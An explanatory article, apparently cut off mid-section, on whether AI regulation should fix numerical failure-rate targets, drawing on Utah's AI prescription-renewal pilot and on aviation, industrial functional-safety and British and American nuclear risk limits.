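# Should AI regulation set numerical targets for acceptable failure rates?

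## What a numerical failure-rate target is

A numerical failure-rate target is a stated maximum for how often a system may fail, such as one failure in 100,000 decisions. Regulators of aircraft, industrial control systems and nuclear plants have used such targets for decades. The best known is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Lawmakers who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly required developers to reduce risk to an "acceptable" or "reasonable" level, and left someone to judge what that level is. Engineers, lawyers and safety researchers disagree about whether the rules should set a number instead.

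The question has already come up in Utah. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions online. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, as Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), so Utah agreed not to enforce some of its own rules against the company for 12 months. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has a physician check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every renewal after it has gone there. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

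The company must also report benchmarks for each phase, including how often the reviewing physician agrees with the AI, but none of these benchmarks has a pass mark. The advance checks end after 250 patients, however often the physician has disagreed with the AI, unless state officials step in. They can do so because either side may end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. The agreement sets no limit on the number of wrong renewals.

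### Failure, hazard, harm and risk

To add that figure, Utah would first have to decide what to count. Suppose the tool renews apixaban, a blood thinner on the approved list, for a patient who has started taking naproxen, a painkiller that makes bleeding more likely. The company's protocol calls for a check on drug interactions, so if the tool misses this one, the renewal is a **failure**, an output or action that breaks the system's stated requirement, whether or not it hurts anyone. Once the patient has both drugs at home, there is a **hazard**, a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. Any bleeding that results is the **harm**.

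A failure by the tool may well not lead to harm. A pharmacist may spot the drug interaction, or the patient may take both drugs for a month without trouble. A hazard can also arise without any failure. If the patient never mentions the naproxen, the hazard is still there even if the tool does everything its protocol requires, and a failure-rate target would not count that case.

**Risk** is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take this definition from international standards in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. **Residual risk** is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. In Utah, those measures include a ban on renewing controlled substances and the pharmacist's right to refer any renewal to a physician. The **operational domain** is the set of stated conditions for which the developer designed the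 system and the regulator approved it. Doctronic's operational domain is renewing Utah residents' prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It excludes new prescriptions and changes of treatment.

A **failure rate** is the number of failures divided by a stated amount of use, and the unit of use is the **denominator**. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, more than three million faces passed the London force's cameras in one year and the system raised 12 false alerts. That is about four per million faces. Someone who cares about how far to trust an alert would divide the same 12 by the number of alerts, and would get a much higher rate, because most faces set off no alert. None of the 12 led to an arrest, and officers review every alert before acting on it, so the count of failures is not a count of wrongful arrests. (Arrest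 is not the only harm a false alert can do, of course. Being stopped in the street is unpleasant enough.)

### What a usable target has to settle

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, gives a formal version of a well-formed target. It ties a maximum failure rate to a frozen configuration of the system, a declared mix of the situations it will meet, a level of statistical confidence, an expiry date and a fallback for when the claim no longer holds. In plainer terms, whoever writes the target has to settle what counts as failure, per what unit of use, in which conditions, with what confidence, and what happens if the system misses it.

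Failure is hard to define, as early results from Utah's AI prescribing pilot show. In the first five months, the tool recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed those cases and often agreed with the AI, which raised the share approved by at least one physician to 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The failure rate is therefore 9% if one physician's doubt counts as a failure, or 3% if a failure requires both physicians to withhold approval. It also depends on the denominator, since 9% of recommendations is about 6.5% of all requests.

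Disagreement with a physician may also be the wrong thing to count. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected in a letter to Utah's medical licensing board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. Most of the recorded disagreements may also have mattered little. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed company-supplied ratings for the reported cases that ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and it recorded no serious safety incidents.

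A tool can also err by being too cautious. Doctronic's tool sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians thought 31% of those referrals overcautious. Such errors are mostly an inconvenience in a refill service, but in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, the two kinds of error differ so much that a single error rate would be close to meaningless. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The tool rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as too urgent, the latter figure coming from the American Academy of Family Physicians' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. A regulator would need a separate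 limit for each kind of error, or an explicit weighting, because telling a patient with a life-threatening condition to wait a day is not the same failure as sending a healthy one to the clinic.

Those percentages describe a set of cases that clinicians composed for a test, in which emergencies were as common as the researchers chose to make them. A target has to name the conditions of real use, and the mix matters as much as the list. deVadoss works out how an acceptable average can coexist with a bad rate for a small group. Say the limit is 1%, the system fails 0.5% of the time for most people, and it fails 10% of the time for one group. The average stays under the limit as long as the group's share of use is smaller than

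(limit − rate for everyone else) ÷ (rate for the group − rate for everyone else),

which here is 0.5 ÷ 9.5, or about 5.3%. A group that makes up 5% of users could therefore meet ten times the permitted failure rate while the system passes. Checking small groups separately is expensive: if auditors sample in proportion to use, a guarantee for a group with 1% of the traffic takes an audit a hundred times the size of the group's own sample. The London figures raise the same worry. In one Metropolitan Police report, covered in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, eight of ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, which is fair as statistics, though it also means that ten alerts cannot rule the imbalance out.

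*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set both the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. Developers would have to certify again after any material update or any change in the operational domain.

Confidence matters because a test covers only a sample of cases. If Doctronic's first 250 patients had one renewal each and every renewal was right, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence and assuming the cases are independent. That figure is the **upper confidence bound**, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at the chosen confidence level. A careful target applies to this bound rather than to the observed failure rate.

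Then there is the consequence. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, Utah can demand fuller reports and a plan to put things right, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. A poor agreement rate is not in itself a breach, though, because the company promised to measure the rate and never promised a value. With the missing parts filled in, a target for Utah might read: for this version of the tool, on requests to renew the listed drugs for Utah residents, no more than one approval in 1,000 may overlook an interaction that the protocol covers; the company must show this at 95% confidence on a random sample of real requests, and again after each update; if it cannot, physicians go back to checking renewals before they reach the pharmacy. (The one in 1,000 is invented. Choosing it is the political part.)

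### One tool, three figures

Even a complete target leaves open which number a regulator should care about. Take an imaginary triage tool that makes 2 million decisions a year about 400,000 people, with one harmful error per 100,000 decisions. Dividing 2 million by 100,000 gives 20 harmful errors a year. Spread over 400,000 people, and assuming that no one suffers two, that is a risk of 5 in 100,000 a year for each person, or 1 in 20,000. The three figures describe the same performance, but they come apart as soon as use grows:

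| Use of the tool | Harmful errors per 100,000 decisions | Harmful errors a year | Yearly risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million decisions, 400,000 people | 1 | 20 | 5 in 100,000 |
| The same people use it twice as often | 1 | 40 | 10 in 100,000 |
| Twice as many people use it | 1 | 40 | 5 in 100,000 |

None of these rows would show a change when measured against a per-decision target. A regulator might accept one harmful error in 100,000 decisions, perhaps because nurses on a telephone line make more, but still refuse to license a product that injures 20 people a year, or 40 once it becomes popular. Another might accept the total because the tool helps so many people, but reject the risk to its heaviest users. The average person in the example gets five decisions a year, while someone with a chronic illness who gets 50 faces a yearly risk of 50 in 100,000, or 1 in 2,000.

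Whether 5 in 100,000 is high depends on the harm. Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. If every harmful error by the triage tool caused a death, its average user's risk would be half the upper limit and fifty times the lower one. Nuclear operators must keep reducing risks in that range as far as is reasonably practicable. Hardly anyone would apply these limits if the typical harm were an extra day of pain.

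### Other kinds of limit

The 1 in 10,000 figure limits the risk to a person from any mixture of failures, bad luck and heavy use, whereas a failure-rate target limits how often one system fails. Koessler and colleagues use the broader term **risk threshold** for any limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish it from two other limits in rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

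A **capability threshold** is a level of ability in a model, such as being able to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which its developer must add safeguards. Developers can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate the resulting risk, which also depends on who has access to the model and what they want. A capability threshold differs even more from a failure rate, because a model that helps a terrorist may be working exactly as built, in which case no failure is counted.

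Computing-power thresholds are even less directly tied to harm. The European Union's AI Act places general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in a class with extra duties. Koessler and colleagues regard such a figure as a first filter that is easy to measure but only loosely related to a model's ability, and even more loosely to its risk.

Process rules govern what people do. One example is Utah's requirement that a physician check each early renewal. Doctronic could comply with it perfectly while its tool got half the renewals wrong. Even if the physicians caught the errors, compliance wouldn't show how many there were. A duty to measure is also a process rule. New York City's law on AI in hiring requires independent auditors to test for bias and publish what they find, but Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) pointed out in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*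 that it set no level a tool must reach. They contrasted this with refrigerators, whose energy use US law limits to a maximum number of kilowatt-hours a year.

The refrigerator limit is binding. A number can also be indicative, a goal that officials weigh along with other evidence. Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate AI risk reliably, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions about frontier models but not determine them. A number can also be absolute, such as one harmful error in 100,000 decisions, or relative. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, uses a relative measure, reporting that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Under a standard like that, the more physicians disagree among themselves, the more the AI is allowed to disagree with them.

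Most AI law currently sets no number for acceptable failure or harm. Levy and Perl compared the main European, Chinese and American frameworks and found none that defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires only that the residual risk of a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable". Some critics would fix failure rates in law, while others would keep the judgement but make developers justify it with evidence. Another proposal would measure AI against people who do the same task. A more modest proposal, for frontier models, would use risk numbers only to decide where to set other limits, such as capability thresholds.

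## How aviation, industrial control and nuclear regulators use numbers

Advocates of numerical limits for AI often cite aviation, where regulators use a limit of one failure per billion hours for functions such as flight control. The regulators apply this figure to particular kinds of failure on a particular type of aircraft, treat it as guidance, and give software no failure rate. It is therefore a narrower precedent than Levy and Perl suggest when they take it as proof that regulators can set verifiable numbers for very complex systems. British and American nuclear regulators also keep their best-known numbers in guidance or policy, and express the binding duties in words.

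### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

US rules for airliners require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and they forbid any design in which a single failure could cause one. The rules give no figure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplies it in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same scale. The worse the effect, the less often it may happen:

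| Class of failure | Typical effect | Required likelihood | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
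| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

The scale applies to what the FAA calls failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in it. Total loss of flight control counts as one failure condition, however many broken parts contribute to it. To find its probability, a manufacturer predicts how many times it will occur over the working lives of all aircraft of that type, and divides by their total flight hours. If a condition is dangerous only during part of a flight, such as landing, the FAA applies the limit to each flight, so that hours spent cruising don't lower the calculated rate. The limits are approximate because data on component failures are seldom precise, so a calculated rate of three per billion hours can still pass.

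British regulators arrived at one in a billion while certifying Concorde. The FAA's history of the figure gives the reasoning:

1. In the 1960s, severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of them came from the aircraft's own systems. The systems of a new aircraft should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
3. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. An equal share for each is one in 10 million divided by 100, or one in a billion.

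The Concorde standard stopped at the second step, limiting the total probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to one in 10 million. Checking that total proved impractical because engineers had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results. Dividing the limit among the failure conditions let them judge each one separately.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the same figure another way. Suppose that 100 aircraft of the same type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 catastrophic failure conditions each, and none of these 100 conditions should occur in the life of the fleet, each condition can be allowed to occur no more than about once in a billion hours. But Rushby points out that manufacturers now build some types in the thousands, and that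 airlines fly them more intensively and for longer. Even at the same hours per aircraft, a fleet of 5,000 would fly about 500 million hours. If all 100 conditions occurred at exactly the limit, that fleet would have around 50 catastrophic failures on average.

No airliner type has come near that. The FAA has kept the figures since Concorde because airliners' safety in service, which depends on the whole method and not just the numbers, remains acceptable. When the agency first adopted them in 1982, its main aim was to stop the spread of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. Regulators started from the existing accident rate and required new systems not to worsen it, rather than working out from first principles what risk a passenger ought to accept.

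The FAA's circular has no legal force, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply with the rule. Meeting the figure provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculation that puts it below one in a billion does not make the design acceptable. The values are also not targets for the accident rate.

The FAA does not use probabilities for some risks. So many different events can lead to an evacuation that it cannot define scenarios for calculating how often certain cabin safety equipment would fail when people need it. It asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also considers it infeasible, at present, to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots and maintenance staff. Manufacturers have to show that the crew would notice a warning and could reasonably be expected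 to respond in time. Specialists judge this with the help of simulators and flight tests.

### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

A fault in the software that moves an airliner's control surfaces could be catastrophic. Manufacturers show that such software is fit to fly by following DO-178C, an industry standard for developing airborne software. The FAA accepts the standard in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). DO-178C lists objectives, activities for meeting them, and the evidence a developer must produce. More objectives apply to software whose failure could be more severe. Under the previous version, DO-178B, Rushby counts 66 for Level A, which covers software that could contribute to a catastrophe, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. Level E is for software that cannot affect safety.

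For one Level A objective, developers write tests from the requirements, then measure whether those tests exercise the decisions in the code in enough combinations. If the tests leave some code unexercised, the requirements may be too vague, or the program may contain code that no requirement calls for. Developers who meet the objective learn about the requirements and the code, but they do not measure how often the program fails.

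The standard also offers no way to convert a software level into a failure rate. It states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, 2022). Engineers therefore cannot enter "Level A" in a safety calculation as they would a pump's failure rate.

Rushby calls this a conundrum. The aircraft has to meet a limit on how often things go wrong, yet the evidence for its software concerns whether the code is correct, and a higher level simply requires more such evidence. He favours an answer that other researchers had developed: treat the evidence as raising the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Only imperfect software can fail, so

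probability of failure = probability that the software is imperfect × probability that it fails if imperfect.

As a hypothetical example, if assessors gave a program one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, and expected an imperfect one to fail once in 1,000 uses, the overall failure rate would be one in a million. The formula shows how more checking could justify a lower rate. But to use it, assessors must put a number on their own confidence, which regulators do not ask them to do.

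Airborne software has a very good safety record. According to *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner carrying passengers to a software failure. The paper found no public evidence of the defect rate that Level A achieves, or of any difference between the levels. It cites one comparison in which automated code analysis found no significant difference in anomalies between Level A and Level B. The safety record therefore supports the regime as a whole, but it cannot show how much the standard contributed.

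It also depends on what counts as a software failure. In several of the incidents that the 2014 paper reviews, including an Airbus A320 that overran a runway in Warsaw, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances that nobody had foreseen. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, followed the same pattern. Flight-control software acted as designed on readings from a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Levy and Perl write that no crash has come from a failure of software certified under the standard. That claim holds only because "failure" here means a departure from requirements. Congress responded to the crashes with a certification law in 2020. The FAA's 2024 circular, which implements part of that law, emphasises clearer documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond, but the one-in-a-billion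 figure did not change.

Aviation limits how often an airliner's flight-control function may fail, and states that limit as a number, but it does not require the software to demonstrate a failure rate. Levy and Perl's proposal goes further, because a developer would show statistically that a trained network fails less often than a fixed limit.

### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants, machinery and much other industrial equipment rely on automatic protection, such as a device that cuts off the feed to a vessel when the pressure gets too high. **Functional safety** is the part of safety that depends on control or protection systems working correctly. The main international standard for it, IEC 61508, sorts protection functions into four bands of required reliability, called **safety integrity levels (SILs)**.

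Each band has two scales, because some functions work all the time and others hardly ever. The HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, draws the line at one use a year. If a function has to act no more often than that, engineers state the probability that it fails when called on. For a function in more frequent or continuous use, they state dangerous failures per hour. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the bands:

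| SIL | Occasional use: probability of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

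The per-attempt and per-hour scales look very different, but they roughly agree where they meet, at one attempt a year. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so a function that acts once a year and fails once in 10,000 attempts fails about once in 100 million hours. Each figure is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 on its scale.

Suppose that a vessel in a chemical plant would burst about once in 10 years if nothing intervened, and that the company and its regulator regard a burst as tolerable no more than 5 times in 100,000 years. The protection function then has to satisfy

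probability of failing when needed ≤ tolerable frequency ÷ frequency without protection = 0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005.

The automatic cut-off may fail at most 5 times in 10,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 3. If the company adds a relief valve that fails once in 100 demands, and the valve and the cut-off fail independently, the vessel would burst only once in 1,000 years even without the cut-off. The cut-off may then fail up to 5 times in 100 demands, so SIL 1 is enough. A SIL therefore describes how reliably a function must work in a particular plant, and neither a component nor an AI model has a SIL independent of where it is used.

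The calculation needs two inputs, the frequency of dangerous events and the tolerable frequency, and a company could get an easier target by being optimistic about either. IEC 61508 limits optimism about the first. A company may not assume that its ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless it has built that system to the standard as well. The standard does not set the tolerable frequency, which depends on society's values. Training material on the standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society".

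Carmakers use a related scheme, ISO 26262, to rate hazards by how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could keep control. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, explains that only the worst combination of the three gets the highest level, D, which he equates to roughly one failure in 100 million hours. Some kinds of unwanted self-steering are level D, while a failure of both rear lights is level A. Lohn notes that more automation leaves the driver less able to step in, so the same fault can move to a higher level. For example, a lane-keeping system rated on the assumption that an attentive driver can step in would need a new rating in a car without one.

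Lohn also shows that the error rate a component must meet looks very different when use is measured in decisions rather than hours. A component that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every wrong decision counted as a failure, aviation's limit for minor failures, one in 1,000 hours, would allow only about 3 errors in 100 million decisions. Designers do not have to make the component that good, since one misread image need not cause a car to brake. They can require several images to agree, add a different kind of sensor or restrict where the car drives. But they would then have to show that errors do not persist from one image to the next, or occur in the camera and the other sensor at the same time.

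### Random and systematic failure

That last condition depends on why things fail. Under IEC 61508, a **random hardware failure** comes from physical degradation, such as a valve corroding or a circuit wearing out, and happens at an unpredictable time. Engineers can estimate the failure rate from records of similar parts, and they can lower the system's rate by adding backups. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 demands, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same demand once in a million demands.

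A **systematic failure** comes from an error in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can hold values only up to 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times in a row, then the counter returns to zero and the output is wrong. No part has worn out, any other copy of the program will fail the same way, and a spare copy running alongside would fail at the same moment.

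For random hardware failures, IEC 61508 has engineers calculate a failure rate from data on the parts, how often they are tested and how much redundancy the design has. For systematic failures, it prescribes methods for specifying, designing, reviewing and testing the system, which become more demanding as the SIL rises. The SIL 3 cut-off in the chemical plant needs both a calculated hardware failure rate inside the band and a development process rigorous enough for SIL 3.

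Unlike DO-178C, IEC 61508 also allows statistics for software. It recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4, and an optional annex sets out how much failure-free operation would support each band. Daniels and Tudor attribute the reasoning to Ladkin and Littlewood, who argue that software always fails in the same circumstances, but nobody knows when those circumstances will next arise, so the failures are uncertain to the user and can be assigned a probability. Daniels and Tudor object that this probability is not constant. It can depend on what the program has done before, as with the counter, or on changes in its surroundings. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February may run for almost four years without an error and fail the next day.

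The dispute matters for AI because a trained model's errors are systematic. If it misreads a certain kind of X-ray, it will tend to do so in every hospital that uses it. (Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same question may get a right answer once and a wrong one later, but training fixed the odds.) Under Ladkin and Littlewood's argument, a regulator can still speak of a model's failure rate, provided that the mix of cases is known and stays much the same. That rate depends on the model's surroundings as well as the model, so a regulator cannot apply it to a new hospital as it often can apply a valve's failure rate to a similar plant.

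Systematic errors also make backups less useful. A second copy of the same model adds almost nothing, and a different model may help less than its makers hope. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Daniels and Tudor recount, people working separately wrote programs to the same requirements. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Hatton's later analysis of the same data still found that a majority vote among three versions was, on average, 5 to 9 times more reliable than a single version. That gain is worthwhile but much smaller than three independent versions would have given.

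### Tolerable risk in Britain

Someone still has to set the tolerable frequency. The HSE published a framework for doing so in 1988, for nuclear power stations, and extended it to other industries in 2001. It divides an individual's yearly risk of death into three regions. For the public, the boundaries are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the same ones the British nuclear industry uses. For workers, they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The HSE allows risks above the upper boundary only in exceptional circumstances, and regulators do not usually press for further reductions below the lower one. Risks between the two are "tolerable", meaning that people live with them for the sake of a benefit, provided that someone keeps them under control and reduces them where practicable.

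Inside the tolerable region the operator must bring risk down until it is **"as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP)**, which means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose that 50 workers each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 5,000. Their employer should expect one death in a century. New guarding would halve the risk and last 20 years, so on average it would prevent a tenth of a death. If the employer values a prevented death at £2 million, the benefit comes to £200,000. Guarding that costs £300,000 is a poor bargain on those figures, but the cost is not grossly out of proportion and the employer should install it. At £5 million the employer could reasonably refuse. (All the sums are illustrative, and the HSE sets no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes gross.)

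ALARP has legal force through the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer who is prosecuted must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The numerical limits are only guidelines. An employer whose workers face a risk of 1 in 5,000 meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 but can still be breaking the law if a cheap guard would have reduced the risk to 1 in 10,000. A numerical limit alone would give the employer no reason to fit that guard.

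The chemical company cannot take its limit of 5 bursts in 100,000 years directly from the HSE's figures, because those cover all the dangers of a workplace or site. It has to estimate how often someone is near the vessel and how likely a burst is to kill them, then allow for the risk from every other hazard on the site. An AI regulator that started with a tolerable risk to patients would have to do a similar calculation before setting a failure rate for one triage tool.

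### Safety goals for American reactors

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered how safe nuclear plants should be. It consulted the public, tried out a draft policy, and in 1986 adopted a policy statement with two qualitative goals. People living near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The risk to society from nuclear plants should be no greater than the risk from generating electricity by other viable means, and should not add significantly to other risks.

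The Commission then defined "significant" numerically. For an average person living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population within about 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. At the time, roughly 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The goals therefore came to annual risks of about 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

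Such figures are hard to use in engineering because they depend on the weather, the evacuation and where people live, as well as on the reactor. In its 1986 statement, the NRC suggested for further study that a large release of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Over the following decade it settled on subsidiary figures that analysts could calculate more easily: serious damage to the reactor core no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release no more than once in 100,000. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met the core damage figure would average one such accident a century.

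None of these numbers is a condition of a licence. A reactor has to comply with detailed rules on things such as cooling systems, containment and staffing, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough or whether a proposed change is worth making. Koessler and colleagues call American nuclear regulators an exception, because companies in most industries compare estimated risk directly with the threshold. Some of those thresholds are binding, such as the stricter risk limits that American oil and gas facilities have to observe around schools, hospitals and prisons.

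The 0.1% rule sets the limit relative to the other dangers of ordinary life, rather than the performance of a human doing the same job, so it tightens automatically as those dangers decline. Choosing a comparison would be harder for an AI system. People who live near a reactor bear most of its risk but get much the same electricity as everyone else. A patient who uses a triage tool gets both the benefit and the risk, and might reasonably accept more than a thousandth of the background danger in exchange for an answer in the middle of the night.

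### Which of these conditions AI meets

Aviation's figure began with counts of accidents and hours flown. Few uses of AI have similar records. Driverless cars come closest, since their operators log distances and report crashes. No one has a reliable count of the people harmed by consulting a general chatbot about their health. A regulator could still set a target for such a chatbot, but could not tell whether it was stricter or laxer than present practice. Accident records provide lessons as well as a baseline. Rushby credits much of aviation's safety to investigators who look for the underlying causes of every accident and incident, and to regulators who put the lessons into later standards.

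The older regimes also deal with functions whose failures someone can list in advance. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can bring down an aircraft on approach. Its software may be complex, but the only failures that matter are false alerts, misleading information and a loss of prediction. Utah's prescription tool is similar, since it can renew a drug wrongly, withhold one wrongly or stop working. There is no such list for a general-purpose model that drafts contracts, writes code and counsels bereaved people. It looks more like the evacuation equipment, for which the FAA gave up on probabilities because it could not define the scenarios.

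The aviation figures also exclude deliberate misuse. The FAA has manufacturers consider external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage. Misuse is a large part of the worry about the most capable AI models.

AI does work that otherwise calls for a trained person, such as reading an X-ray or deciding whether a patient can wait. Aviation regulators set no numerical target for pilots, and instead license them through examinations, supervised hours and continued checks on fitness. Lohn considered licensing AI in a similar way but judged in 2020 that software standards were more practical for the time being. His reason was that every copy of a model shares the same faults, whereas human operators differ, so one pilot's bad habit does not spread to the whole fleet. But because the copies are the same, a regulator can also test one model far more thoroughly than it could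 test every pilot.

Aviation changes more slowly than AI. Rushby puts the gap between generations of aircraft at 10 to 20 years, and the software standard was revised only three times between 1982 and 2012. AI developers often replace a model within months, before much evidence about the old one has come in. AI systems also vary more than airliners or medical devices. Rushby thought that a uniform standard suits airliners because they are fundamentally alike, and might suit medical devices less well because there are so many kinds.

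Aviation has few manufacturers, most with long experience, and the FAA follows their software through development. But the FAA relies heavily on engineers whom it approves and the manufacturers employ. Rushby recognised the objection that these engineers are checking their own employers' work, but thought the arrangement defensible because insiders know the system best. The 737 MAX crashes, which happened after he wrote, made it harder to defend. AI regulators start from a weaker position. Levy and Perl report that the United States had no binding federal AI law in early 2026, and they cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers's view that providers under the EU's AI Act largely certify themselves.

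A narrow medical tool with a fixed version, a known set of patients and a regulator who sees every error report could meet most of these conditions. Utah's pilot comes close, apart from its short record. The case for using aviation's method is much weaker for general-purpose models.

### Standards for AI in 2026

Standards bodies have begun to adapt the older methods to AI, starting with bounded functions. The main international document on AI in functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. It sorts AI into technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods to show that it has the required properties, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, but its sponsors have been working on a fuller specification. Carmakers have a separate 2024 document, ISO/PAS 8800, on the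 safety of AI in road vehicles.

In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on formal guidance. EUROCAE, which publishes the European counterpart to DO-178C, has a working group on certifying neural networks for aircraft. Levy and Perl (2026) still describe the group's task as finding a viable route to certification.

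Mathematical proof might let regulators avoid failure rates altogether. Researchers have proved that small neural networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, with about 300 neurons each, satisfy exact safety properties. Such proofs are closer to DO-178C's concern with correctness than to a limit of one in a billion. But according to Levy and Perl, the computation becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, and it requires full access to the network's internal values, which commercial developers rarely give.

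## The case for fixing failure rates in law

Any system that learns from data will make mistakes, so an official who approves one accepts some error rate, even if nobody has calculated it. Levy and Perl compare this with speed limits. Drivers who keep to the limit still kill people, and societies accept those deaths because people want to get around. Levy and Perl think regulators should make a similar trade-off for AI, and that it is more honest to write down the failure rate being accepted.

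The comparison with speed limits only partly supports fixing failure rates in law. A speed limit restricts how people drive but sets no figure for acceptable deaths, so a society can evidently tolerate a failure rate without putting it into law. The case for doing so with AI depends on who chooses the rate when the law doesn't. For example, software that looks for disease in photographs of the eye gives each photograph a score, and someone has to pick the score above which the patient goes to a specialist. A lower cut-off catches more disease but sends more healthy people to appointments they don't need, and in practice no cut-off eliminates both errors. If the law gives no figure, the developer, rather than a public authority as with speed limits, picks the cut-off and so decides how many missed cases to accept in order to avoid unnecessary appointments.

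### A public choice that outsiders can check

Engineers can measure what each cut-off would do, but they can't tell from those measurements which result is acceptable. Levy and Perl therefore argue that the acceptable failure rate has to come from outside the project. They would also fix it in advance, as engineers fix a safety integrity level (SIL) before they design a protection system. Otherwise, a company could measure a failure rate of 3% and then write a justification for 3%, as it could have done for almost any other rate.

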